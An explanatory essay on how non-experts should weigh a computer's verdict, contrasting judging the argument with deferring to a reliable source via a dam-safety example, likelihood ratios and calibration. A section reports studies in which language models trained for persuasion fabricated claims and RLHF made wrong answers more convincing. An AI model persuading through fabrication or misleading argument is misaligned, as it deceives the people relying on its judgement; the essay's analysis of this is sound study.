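# How non-experts should judge a computer's verdict: trusting the argument or trusting its source

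## What it means to take a computer's word

People learn most of what they know from what others tell them. Most people have never measured the distance to the Moon or run a vaccine trial, so they believe those who have. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and what justifies belief, call this learning from testimony, and they disagree about when a non-expert is entitled to rely on it. The same question now arises with computers, because people ask them about medicine, law or engineering and often get answers with reasons they can't assess.

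Suppose a small town owns an old earth dam, and none of its councillors is an engineer. The council runs a program on the dam's survey data, and the program returns the verdict "unsafe" with forty pages of technical argument about seepage and slope stability. Repairs would cost more than the town's yearly budget, and a breach would flood the houses below. The council is the judge, meaning whoever must decide whether to accept the verdict. The program is the source, meaning the person or machine the claim comes from.

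The council could trust the argument or the program. Trusting one does not require trusting the other, since a program with a poor record can produce a sound argument, and a program with an excellent record can give a flawed argument for a true verdict. Checking the argument takes knowledge of soil mechanics, while checking the program takes a list of its past verdicts and the facts about the dams concerned.

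### Why nobody escapes dependence

A council that tried to learn enough engineering to settle the matter itself would be following an ideal of thinking for oneself that Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, found in Kant and Descartes. He argued that people who follow this ideal across the board end up with worse beliefs, because there is too much evidence and much of it is open only to people with long training. Hardwig's layperson, B, has not carried out the inquiry behind an expert's claim and could not do so, cannot assess the evidence from that inquiry, and may not even understand how it supports the claim. B can still be rational in believing the claim, because B can have good reasons to believe that the expert, A, has good reasons for it. Anyone who denies this has to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and accept that individuals become less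 rational as their culture learns more.

Hardwig thought B's reasons were strange because they show that A knows the subject but don't support the claim itself. On this view, the case that the dam is unsafe gets no stronger when the council learns that a good engineer made it. Someone who thinks in probabilities will object that a competent engineer's warning is evidence in the sense that it makes danger more likely, given what the council knows. Hardwig anticipated this objection, and little in his argument depends on the word "evidence". He needed the claim that B's reasons depend on A's, so that a sound chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence itself.

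Checking up on the expert only lengthens the chain of trust. If the councillors ask a university engineer whether the program is any good, they now rely on the engineer as well. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and relied on computers to isolate the 47 that involved charmed particles, a short-lived kind. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardwig's point to AI agents, programs that search and act with little supervision. These agents may get their information from other agents, so there could be several machines between the council and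 anyone who has looked at a dam.

Hardwig did allow laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert. The expert may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument on its merits. The council has such a ground if the firm that supplied the town's program also sells dam repairs. Hardwig also held that when the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend belief or admit that they are choosing on some nonrational basis.

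Hardwig's argument assumes that experts do better than laypeople on the question at hand. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi disputes this for judgements under uncertainty. He reads the empirical evidence as showing that experts are not right significantly more often than novices, or even than chance. If he is right about a field, Hardwig's argument gives no reason to defer to experts in it. The argument applies to a program only if the program also does better than laypeople, but this is often easier to test, because one can run a program on a thousand old cases with known outcomes in an afternoon.

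Hardwig's formula also fits a program awkwardly because B trusts A for having conducted a sustained inquiry, which the dam program may not have done. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems can still be epistemic authorities, sources so much better placed than you on a subject that you have reason to believe their output. He thinks demonstrated reliability matters more than whether the system has beliefs. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, are more cautious. People trust clocks and calculators because of their design and performance, without treating them as authorities, and Lack and colleagues worry that a chatbot's fluent prose leads people to treat it as an authority when its performance doesn't justify this. Both accounts give the council reason to look for evidence of what this program does well.

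### What a judge can inspect

How much of that evidence a judge can get depends on the kind of output. The simplest kind is a calculation or an instrument reading, such as the water pressure from a gauge inside the dam. Even a councillor who doesn't know how the gauge works can repeat the measurement, put a second gauge beside the first, or redo a sum on another machine. Ordinary experience also helps. Lack and colleagues mention a washing machine that displays an end time, which its owner can compare with when the cycle stops. The law professor Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), counts even a pendulum clock as a source, since anyone who uses its reading depends on the clock being right. A machine that only copies DNA so that an analyst can test it is a tool instead, because its output is not a claim that could be false.

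A statistical score gives the council less to examine. A program fitted to the records of past dams might give this one a risk of 71 out of 100. The council can check that the right height and age went in, and can ask what happened to other dams with similar scores. But the number comes without reasons, so almost everything the council can learn is about the source. Roth calls the possible faults inside such a system "black box dangers": a falsehood built into the design, imprecise or ambiguous output, or unsound analysis. A layperson cannot detect any of these from the number.

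A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, gives its answer in prose, along with written reasons. The council can look up the references, ask for a plainer explanation, or object to a step. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people do argue with AI answers in this way, which they don't do with a thermometer reading. But Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them against the source.

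The written reasons also may not show how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues point to studies in which the two did not match, and note that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model. This hardly matters to a council that can check the argument, because a sound argument is sound however it was written. It matters a good deal to a council that cannot check the steps and reads the forty pages for signs of a careful source, because those pages may have had little to do with the verdict.

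Finally, some programs produce a proof in a formal language, and a second program, called a proof checker, can test whether each step follows by fixed rules. The judge then doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the program that found it. The judge still needs some assurance that the formal statement matches the question. A proof can establish that the dam will hold if its soil has a certain strength, but somebody has to test the soil to find out whether it has that strength.

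### What a warning is worth

Set the forty pages aside for now and take only the verdict. Suppose that one dam in ten of this type is unsafe. Suppose also that someone has tried the program on dams whose condition engineers had already established, and that it flagged 90% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones. For a hundred dams that gives:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 18 | 27 |
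| Not flagged | 1 | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Reliability is how often a source is right on questions of a given kind. The program is right about 81 of these hundred dams, since it rightly flags 9 and rightly passes 72. A program that never flagged any dam would be right about 90, but it would miss every unsafe one. Because a single figure for reliability can be badly misleading, the council should ask how often the program is right about unsafe dams and how often it is right about safe ones.

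The likelihood ratio puts the two together. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false; in the medical terms of *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, how many times more likely a test result is in people with the disease than in people without it. For a flag it comes to 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. To use it, turn the starting probability into odds and multiply:

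odds before the flag: 10 to 90, or 1/9

odds after the flag: 1/9 × 4.5 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one in three, so the flag has raised the probability of danger from 10% to 33%. This matches the table, where 9 of the 27 flagged dams are unsafe. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale for medical tests, in which a ratio between 2 and 5 is a small increase and only a ratio above 10 is "large and often conclusive". The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If the council's dam belonged to a group in which half were unsafe, the same flag would raise the probability to 82%, but if only one in a hundred were unsafe, it would raise it to about 4%.

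A salesman would tell the council, correctly, that the program catches 90% of unsafe dams, since it flags 9 of the 10 in the "Unsafe" column. But this does not mean that 90% of flagged dams are unsafe. Only 9 of the 27 dams in the "Flagged" row are. For that share to reach 90%, the program could wrongly flag only one of the 90 safe dams, and it flags 18.

Trained people often mix these up. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer recalls an informal study in which David Eddy gave American doctors the figures for a breast-cancer screening test and asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. The answer was 7.7%, but about 95 in 100 of the doctors put it at around 75%. Lawyers call one form of this error the prosecutor's fallacy. The Council of the Inns of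 Court and the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) gives the example of *R v Doheny*, a rape case in which an expert calculated that about one person in 40 million would match the blood and DNA evidence. Under questioning, he then gave the same figure as the chance that the attacker was anyone but Doheny, and the Court of Appeal later allowed Doheny's appeal.

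Counting cases, as in the table, helps people solve these problems. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two problems of this type, one with counts and one with percentages. The problem with counts was solved by 68% of students, and the one with percentages by 36%. The two problems were different, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But after an hour's training in turning percentages into counts, 64% solved the percentage problem.

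### When the source states its confidence

Many programs also report a confidence level with their verdicts. A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are true. If the dam program printed "90% certain" beside every flag, it would be badly overconfident, because only a third of its flags are correct. If it instead printed a 33% chance of danger beside each flagged dam and 1.4% beside each of the others, it would be well calibrated while flagging the same dams. Good calibration alone is not worth much, though, because a program that printed 10% for every dam would also be well calibrated but would not help the council tell which dams are more likely to be dangerous.

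Accuracy and calibration don't always go together in language models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that the models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. This is a problem for laypeople, who most need help with the hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average stated chance was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so the gap may well be smaller for confidence in a finished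 answer. Still, resolving one open research problem in ten takes great ability, and someone who trusted the model's forecasts because of that ability would have overestimated its success rate about sixfold.

### Three ways to respond

The council's 33% depends on rates that somebody measured on dams that somebody else inspected, which adds two links to Hardwig's chain. The figure also doesn't take the program's forty-page argument into account. If the program gives equally long and fluent arguments for its false alarms, the presence of an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 33%. To change it, the councillors would have to recognise some feature of the argument that is more common with true warnings than with false ones.

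They can respond in three ways. They can weigh the argument and believe the verdict as far as the reasons support it, hoping that an argument they had fully checked would screen off its source, so that the program's record would add no further evidence. They can defer to the program, either giving its verdict the weight its record justifies or, on a stricter view called preemption, which Lange rejects, letting the verdict replace their own reasons. Or they can withhold belief about whether the dam is safe until they have better evidence than a flag and an argument they cannot follow.

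## The case for judging the argument

If the councillors weigh the forty pages on their merits, they are following the advice of a 2007 blog post, *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argued that someone who fully understands an argument learns very little more from knowing who made it. The preference for argument over authority is much older. The philosopher John Locke, quoted in Fallacy Files' *Misleading Appeal to Authority*, listed the appeal to authority among four sorts of argument and wrote that only the sort he called *ad judicium* "brings true instruction with it". Yudkowsky added an explanation in terms of probability.

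### Two scenarios

Yudkowsky describes two scenarios. In the first, Arthur hears one surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur thinks Barry has a 90% chance of being right and Charles a 10% chance. In the second, David and Ernie make surprising claims about physics. David explains his in detail and gives references, while Ernie's explanation needs several leaps of faith. Both say they have given the best explanation they can, and Arthur thinks David has a 90% chance of being right and Ernie a 10% chance.

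At first, Barry's reputation seems to give him as much of a lead over Charles as David's argument gives him over Ernie. Arthur then asks all four for whatever he hasn't heard yet. Barry and Charles give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and Barry's lead almost vanishes. David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials, whether strong or weak, and David keeps his lead. An argument is therefore worth hearing even when the speaker's authority is known, and once it has been heard, the authority adds little.

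### How an argument could make its source irrelevant

Yudkowsky explained this with the example of a sprinkler. Suppose it runs for 10% of the night, and nothing else wets the pavement beside it. While it runs, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 90%. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night then adds nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

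This is screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the definition from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A fact C screens off B from A when two conditions hold:

P(A | B) > P(A)

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

In the example, night (B) is evidence that the pavement is slippery (A), but it adds nothing for someone who already knows that the sprinkler is running (C).

For argument and authority, Yudkowsky drew this chain of causes:

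truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have better arguments behind them than false ones, and experts tend to change their minds when they meet better arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign of a good argument, and a good argument is a sign of truth. If truth affects the expert only through the argument, then the expert's opinion adds nothing for someone who knows how good the argument is:

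P(true | argument, authority) = P(true | argument)

A companion post, *Hug the Query*, generalizes this into advice to look for evidence as close as possible to the question. When the Wright brothers said their plane would fly, they were bicycle mechanics, and Lord Kelvin, who doubted it, was a great physicist with far more authority. Anyone who could follow the brothers' calculations and ask Kelvin for his had less reason to care about that difference in authority. Yudkowsky suspected that Kelvin had no calculations, only incredulity. Anyone who watched the plane fly hardly needed the calculations. In the council's case, a breach would be the most direct evidence, but the council would rather decide before one happens. Of the other evidence, tests on the dam's soil are closest to the question, followed by the argument about seepage and then the program's record.

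### What judges gain from the argument

Anyone with the right training can test an argument, whatever their standing. Yudkowsky found a small error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, whom he regarded as the better authority on probability. A reader can redo the algebra to see which of them was right.

Seeing the argument also helps readers find its mistakes. If the program prints only "unsafe", the council may not discover an error until somebody inspects the dam. If the program also prints a calculation that assumes too high a water level, a reader can correct the level and check whether the conclusion still holds. Even a correct calculation is useful, because if it shows that the danger depends on the water level, the council can consider lowering the reservoir before paying for repairs.

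An argument's soundness also doesn't depend on the motive of whoever makes it. A firm that sells dam repairs may be tempted to exaggerate the danger, but if its measurements are accurate and its calculation correctly shows that a dam is unsafe, then the dam is unsafe.

Judging the argument helps only someone who can evaluate it. An open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective gives the example of Joe, who announces at a bus stop that interest rates are about to rise. A listener can ask for Joe's credentials or for his reasons, and the textbook advises that a listener competent to evaluate the reasons should probably ask for those.

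### Testing the charge that the asymmetry is assumed

One reader of *Argument Screens Off Authority* liked the conclusion but found nothing in the post to support it. The reader thought you could rearrange some of the words and argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. In the reader's view, the scenarios only described what Yudkowsky already believed, and the chain of causes assumed what he wanted to show.

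An example with invented numbers helps to test this. Of 200 disputed claims, half are true. Good arguments exist for 90 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. An expert accepts 80% of the claims that have good arguments and 20% of those that don't.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good argument, expert accepts | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Good argument, expert rejects | 18 | 2 | 90% |
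| Bad argument, expert accepts | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Bad argument, expert rejects | 8 | 72 | 10% |

A claim with a good argument is 90% likely to be true whether or not the expert accepts it, so the argument screens off the expert, meaning that the expert's acceptance adds no information once we know the argument is good. The argument, however, still adds information once we know the expert accepts the claim. Of the 100 claims the expert accepts, 74 are true, and examining the argument for one of them changes its probability from 74% to 90% if the argument is good, or to 10% if it is bad. This asymmetry depends on the expert's mistakes. If the expert accepted exactly the claims with good arguments, the expert's acceptance would screen off the argument too.

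Weatherson rejects a view related to the reversed claim, that once a rational person has judged a matter, the judgement screens off the evidence behind it. That view is attractive because it stops people from counting the same evidence twice, once as evidence and again as their own judgement. But Weatherson notes that letting the evidence screen off the judgement prevents double counting equally well. He is writing about a person's own judgements, so his conclusion doesn't settle what to do about an expert's.

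The commenter still has a point, because the table assumes that the expert responds only to the quality of the argument. When challenged about this in the comments on *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky called his chain an obvious first approximation. He argued that giving a theory's supporters more authority does not make the theory true or strengthen the arguments for it. He was willing to add noise and bias as other influences on what experts believe.

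That reply rules out authority as a cause of truth, but the truth of a claim could still influence an expert's belief in ways the stated argument doesn't capture. Another commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* pointed out that mathematicians are often sure of a statement long before they can give even a sketchy proof. To test whether experts know something that the arguments leave out, one could collect claims with equally good arguments and check whether the ones experts accepted turned out to be true more often.

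The dam program's verdict may reflect evidence that its written argument leaves out. Yudkowsky's result holds only if the argument includes every step the speaker took and everything the speaker relied on, and a language model's written reasons may not show how it reached its answer. The program could detect a real sign of danger in the survey data and still justify its verdict poorly. An engineer who found the forty pages unconvincing would be right to discount them, but if the program had an excellent record, its flag would still deserve some weight.

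### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could do without authority altogether. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and a listener cannot make up for that by studying the evidence the speaker mentioned. Judging how strong a step in an argument is may take intuitions that come only with decades of practice. He thought it legitimate to believe a statement about probability slightly more if it came from Jaynes than if it came from himself, but only when other things were equal.

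In the comments, Yudkowsky also accepted a reader's objection that full technical cases, given to audiences able to understand them, are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. He added that it is "certainly a mistake" to believe a nonexpert's plausible verbal argument over mathematics one cannot follow. On global warming, he thought there were so many observations to consider that people would do even worse trying to check them for themselves than trying to work out which authority to trust.

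He still held that people defer too readily when they can evaluate part of an argument, and that as a rule they should rely more on the argument wherever they can. A commenter objected in 2024 that popular cranks are good at rhetoric and that their audiences wrongly believe they understand the technical arguments. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial evaluation may miss it. Cranks are also practised at pointing to things in the expert's case that look like flaws to an untrained audience. Neither side offered measurements, but the commenter's point applies directly to a council that can follow perhaps half of the program's forty pages.

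### When the judge sees only how good an argument seems

The equation P(true | argument, authority) = P(true | argument) requires the judge to know how good the argument is. A layperson knows only how good it seems. One commenter noticed that "argument goodness" in Yudkowsky's chain covers two things, the arguments that persuaded the expert and the argument the listener hears, and that the expert will probably be better at evaluating the listener's version too. The chain therefore needs another branch:

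truth → quality of the argument → how good it seems to the judge

The expert's belief also depends on the quality of the argument, but a layperson can't see that quality directly. In the example of 200 claims, the layperson might find 80% of the good arguments convincing and 70% of the bad ones. Among the claims whose arguments convince the layperson, 76% of those the expert accepts would then be true, compared with 28% of those the expert rejects. The expert's opinion made no difference when the layperson could see the argument's real quality.

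Another commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* described a bright high-school student who checks a proof line by line and finds no errors. A mathematician then glances at the proof and calls it invalid. The student would be wise to hesitate before accepting the proof, even after checking every step.

The same thing happens with the dam, where the flag alone had raised the probability of danger to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the program's arguments would convince a councillor 80% of the time when the flag is true and 70% of the time when it is false. The councillor's being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. The arguments might also convince an engineer 80% of the time when the flag is true, but only 10% of the time when it is false, which gives a ratio of 8.

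| | Likelihood ratio if convinced | Danger if convinced | Danger if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor | 1.14 | 36% | 25% |
| Engineer | 8 | 80% | 10% |

The councillor and the engineer may feel equally sure after reading the forty pages, but the engineer has learned a great deal from them and the councillor almost nothing. Nearly all of the councillor's 36% comes from the program's record. If an equally impressive argument had come from a program that wrongly flags 2% of safe dams instead of 20%, a convinced councillor should put the probability of danger at 85% instead of 36%, and a convinced engineer at 98% instead of 80%. The source therefore matters much more to the councillor, though it would stop mattering only to a reader who never mistook a bad argument for a good one.

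### Arguers selected for their power to convince

A commenter on *Hug the Query* jokingly asked whether people who saw the plane fly should believe their eyes if the Wright brothers were professional magicians. The question shows a weakness in the advice to ignore the speaker. If a speaker is skilled at producing the signs of truth that an audience looks for, the audience needs to know that before it can interpret them.

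In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compared two people who write about a pair of boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes before writing down a conclusion, while a clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because it depends on the signs, whereas the arguer's is evidence only of which owner paid more.

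The individual facts that such an arguer mentions may still be true and relevant, but their weight depends on how the arguer chose them. Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on the rule behind the report:

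- If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker reports any three heads that turned up, and would have kept quiet about tails, it is 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

The report is the same each time, and it is entirely true. But to decide how much weight to give it, the listener has to know about the speaker, which judging the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

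Selection has the same effect on whole arguments. Suppose the firm behind the dam program generates several versions of each argument and tries them on a test reader who reacts just as the judge would. If a version convinces the test reader, the firm sends it to the judge. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the versions are independent, each with the chance of convincing given above.

| Versions tried | Councillor convinced (true / false flags) | Danger if convinced | Engineer convinced (true / false flags) | Danger if convinced |
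|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% / 70% | 36% | 80% / 10% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% / 97% | 34% | 99% / 27% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% / 100% | 33% | 100% / 65% | 43% |

Both rates climb towards 100%, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. After three versions, the councillor's conviction is almost no evidence that the claim is true. The engineer's conviction remains useful evidence for longer, but after ten versions most of the advantage of expertise is gone. In practice the engineer would probably do better, because different arguments for the same false claim tend to share a flaw, and a reader who can see it will reject them all. Expertise protects a judge to the extent that there are false claims for which no argument would convince an expert.

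A failure to convince, by contrast, becomes more informative. A councillor who remains unconvinced should lower the probability of danger to 13% if the firm had three versions to choose from, compared with 25% if it had only one. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the general point that when people know an advocate has picked the evidence, a weaker case than they expected can be a good reason to move away from the advocate's conclusion.

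Training a language model to persuade applies this kind of selection on a far larger scale. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with another model as the juror. Training rewarded the prosecutor for how far it moved the juror towards conviction, with a small bonus for correct formatting. One model raised a sceptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after it. A juror that close to certainty on average can't do much to separate the guilty from the innocent. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

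The training reward made no distinction between honest and dishonest persuasion. Wei and colleagues found that honest appeals to logic were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so were misrepresentation and false information. Developers can change the reward, and the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty came from guiding the models towards acceptable strategies and penalising the others.

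The juror in that experiment was a machine, but there is similar evidence about people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 participants. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Models can learn to mislead even when nobody intends them to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing.

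The training also doesn't require a very large model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained small models this way and got much larger persuasive gains from them. Replacing the councillors with an AI judge would not remove the problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes, and the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge.

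### Checking the parts a layperson can check

A defender of judging the argument can reply that laypeople can check specific claims instead of relying on a general impression. The councillors can look up the citations, redo the arithmetic, compare the measurements with the survey, and see whether page 30 contradicts page 12. Checks like these would probably have caught many of the fabrications in the Old Bailey experiment, where anyone could compare the prosecutor's claims with a fixed list of evidence.

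Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes a small study that suggests how well people can judge arguments by looking for internal faults. Twenty psychology students and twenty trained psychologists judged the arguments in two short texts, with instructions to ignore their own opinions and consider internal consistency and quality. The students were right about 70% of the time and the psychologists about 80%. The students spotted 60% of the weak arguments and the psychologists nearly 80%. This seems to be partly because the psychologists followed the instructions far more often.

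If the texts contained equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, these figures imply that the students accepted about 80% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. For the psychologists the ratio would be about 4. If every true flag came with a strong argument and every false flag with a weak one, careful reading at the students' level would raise the council's 33% to 50%, and at the psychologists' level to 67%. Both are well above 36%. But the texts were only about 400 words long and covered smoking and addiction, a subject close to the readers' own field, and nobody had optimised the weak arguments to persuade them.

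How much the council recovers also depends on where the errors are. Suppose every argument for a false flag contains one fatal error and arguments for true flags contain none. If the council can check three-quarters of the steps, and the error is equally likely to be in any step, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and again raises the probability of danger to 67%. But fatal errors in engineering arguments may seldom be in the citations or the sums. If only a fifth of them are in steps the council can check, a clean result raises the probability to 38%, even if those steps fill thirty of the forty pages.

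A program trained to satisfy councillors who check citations and arithmetic will learn to get both right, and any remaining errors will be in the parts they can't check, such as the choice of a model for how water moves through the soil. If the council picks its checks at random after the firm delivers the argument, it might catch a careless citation anywhere in it. But random checks won't reveal a badly chosen soil model, and the council would have to hire an engineer to find that error.

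## The case for deferring to a reliable source

A council that can't follow the program's argument may still find out how often the program has been right. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that if you have good reason to think a source is better than you at getting the truth on some subject, its verdict should replace your own reasons. She called this preemption and modelled it on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, retells Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and may fear a ticket, but if she accepts the authority of the law, she stops because the law requires it. She still has her other reasons but doesn't weigh them.

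A council that deferred in this way would still know that its dam had stood for eighty years, but it wouldn't count this against the verdict "unsafe". It would have had the same reason to believe a verdict of "safe". Baril notes in a review of *Epistemic Authority* that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a program that assesses dams could be one too.

Zagzebski starts from people's trust in themselves. People can't check their eyesight and memory without relying on them, and she thinks the rational response is to trust them anyway. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in other people too, and a careful person will sometimes conclude that someone else is the better guide. Baril objects that Zagzebski justifies self-trust as a way to resolve a conflict in one's own mind, which gives no reason to trust anyone else. Someone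 who trusted herself in return for a cupcake would likewise have no reason to trust her neighbour. The objection matters little in the council's case, because a council can trust a program for its tested record.

### The track record argument

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz, and an example with numbers shows how it works. Suppose the council has a better program than the one described earlier, and half of all dams of this type are unsafe. The program is right about 90% of the safe dams and 90% of the unsafe ones. A councillor who walks along the dam and forms her own opinion is right 60% of the time, again for both kinds, and her mistakes are independent of the program's. Over a hundred dams:

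| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor agrees | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Councillor disagrees | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raz considers someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. She makes mistakes at the authority's rate where she ends up agreeing with it, and at her own higher rate where she still disagrees. If the councillor stuck to her opinion in 14 of the 42 disagreements, chosen at random, she would be right about 2 of those dams and wrong about 12. Her total would fall from 90 to 80.

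Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, and if they can't tell which trials will be green, they are right only 62.5% of the time. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa on moral advice, where someone who worries that she is biased can't count on further thought to help, because it may be biased too. Councillors who would have to raise taxes to pay for repairs have a similar reason to distrust their own second thoughts about a warning.

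Lackey replies that the argument shows at most that the councillor should always accept the program's verdict, not that she should set her own reasons aside. If she weighed her own reasons along with the verdict, but gave the verdict so much weight that she always accepted it, she would also be right about 90 dams.

### What the dispute amounts to

In this example, then, preemption and weighing lead to the same verdict every time. They differ over how confident the councillor should be. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with all the others. The program's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the councillor's opinion has one of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds:

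if they agree: 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, or 93%

if they differ: 9 / 1.5 = 6, or 86%

The table gives the same figures, since the program is right in 54 of the 58 agreements and 36 of the 42 disagreements. A councillor who replaced her reasons with the program's verdict would be 90% confident every time. Her confidence would match the program's accuracy over all hundred dams, but it would be too low for the dams where she had agreed with the program and too high for those where she hadn't.

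This matters if the council should act only when it is more than 90% confident. Suppose that acting on a true verdict gains one unit and acting on a false one loses nine, so the council breaks even at 90% confidence. If it acts on all hundred verdicts, it gains 90 and loses 90. If it acts only when the councillor agrees, it gains 54 and loses 36, a net gain of 18. Her opinion therefore helps the council decide when to act, even though it should never overturn the program's verdict.

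Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, reports Katherine Dormandy's general version of this point. If an authority believes a claim and you have a separate, compatible reason for it, the two together make the claim more probable than the authority's belief alone does.

The calculation depends on the councillor's mistakes being independent of the program's. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that a layperson usually has nothing independent to add. He imagines Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Her experience of events happening at the same time seems to count against Einstein's view, but he had surely considered that kind of evidence and weighed it better than she could. If she adds it to his verdict, she counts it twice and moves away from the best available judgement.

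In the dam example, if the program states 90% confidence and has already used everything the councillor noticed and weighed it correctly, the council's confidence should stay at 90% whether or not she agrees. If the program gives a verdict without a stated confidence, the council could still learn something from her agreement, because it might be a sign that the case was easy.

The council could test this on past cases. If the program was right 93% of the time when a councillor agreed with it and 86% when she didn't, the councillors' judgments added information, whereas a rate of 90% either way would mean they added none. The disagreement between Grundmann and Dormandy is therefore partly about how often experts have already considered what laypeople know. Grundmann limits preemption to cases where the layperson has no reason to think she has evidence the expert lacks, such as a wet patch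 that appeared after the survey.

It can be hard for a non-expert to know whether an expert has considered their reasons. Jäger retells the story of the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, though he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

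Preemption also works badly with yes-or-no verdicts when one answer is much more common than the other. The program described earlier was right less often than a council that assumed every dam was safe, so by the track record argument, that council has no reason to defer to it. But the council would be foolish to ignore a flag that more than triples the probability of danger. A preemptionist can avoid this problem by deferring to probabilities instead of verdicts, as Jäger's formulation of the view allows.

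### When the authority is wrong

Lackey argues that people should not accept an authority's verdict every time, because they would do better to follow it except when they know it is wrong. Suppose another councillor is also right about 60 dams in a hundred, but she can see the answer at 20 and guesses at the other 80. She would be right about 90 if she always deferred, and about 92 (20 + 72) if she trusted her eyes at the 20 and deferred at the rest.

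But she has to recognise those 20 dams. If she merely feels certain about them, and is right about 16, her total falls to 88. Overruling the program helps only if she is right about those dams more often than the program, which would get 18 of them right. People who overrule machines because they feel sure could therefore do worse than people who never overrule them, even though Lackey's rule is correct as stated.

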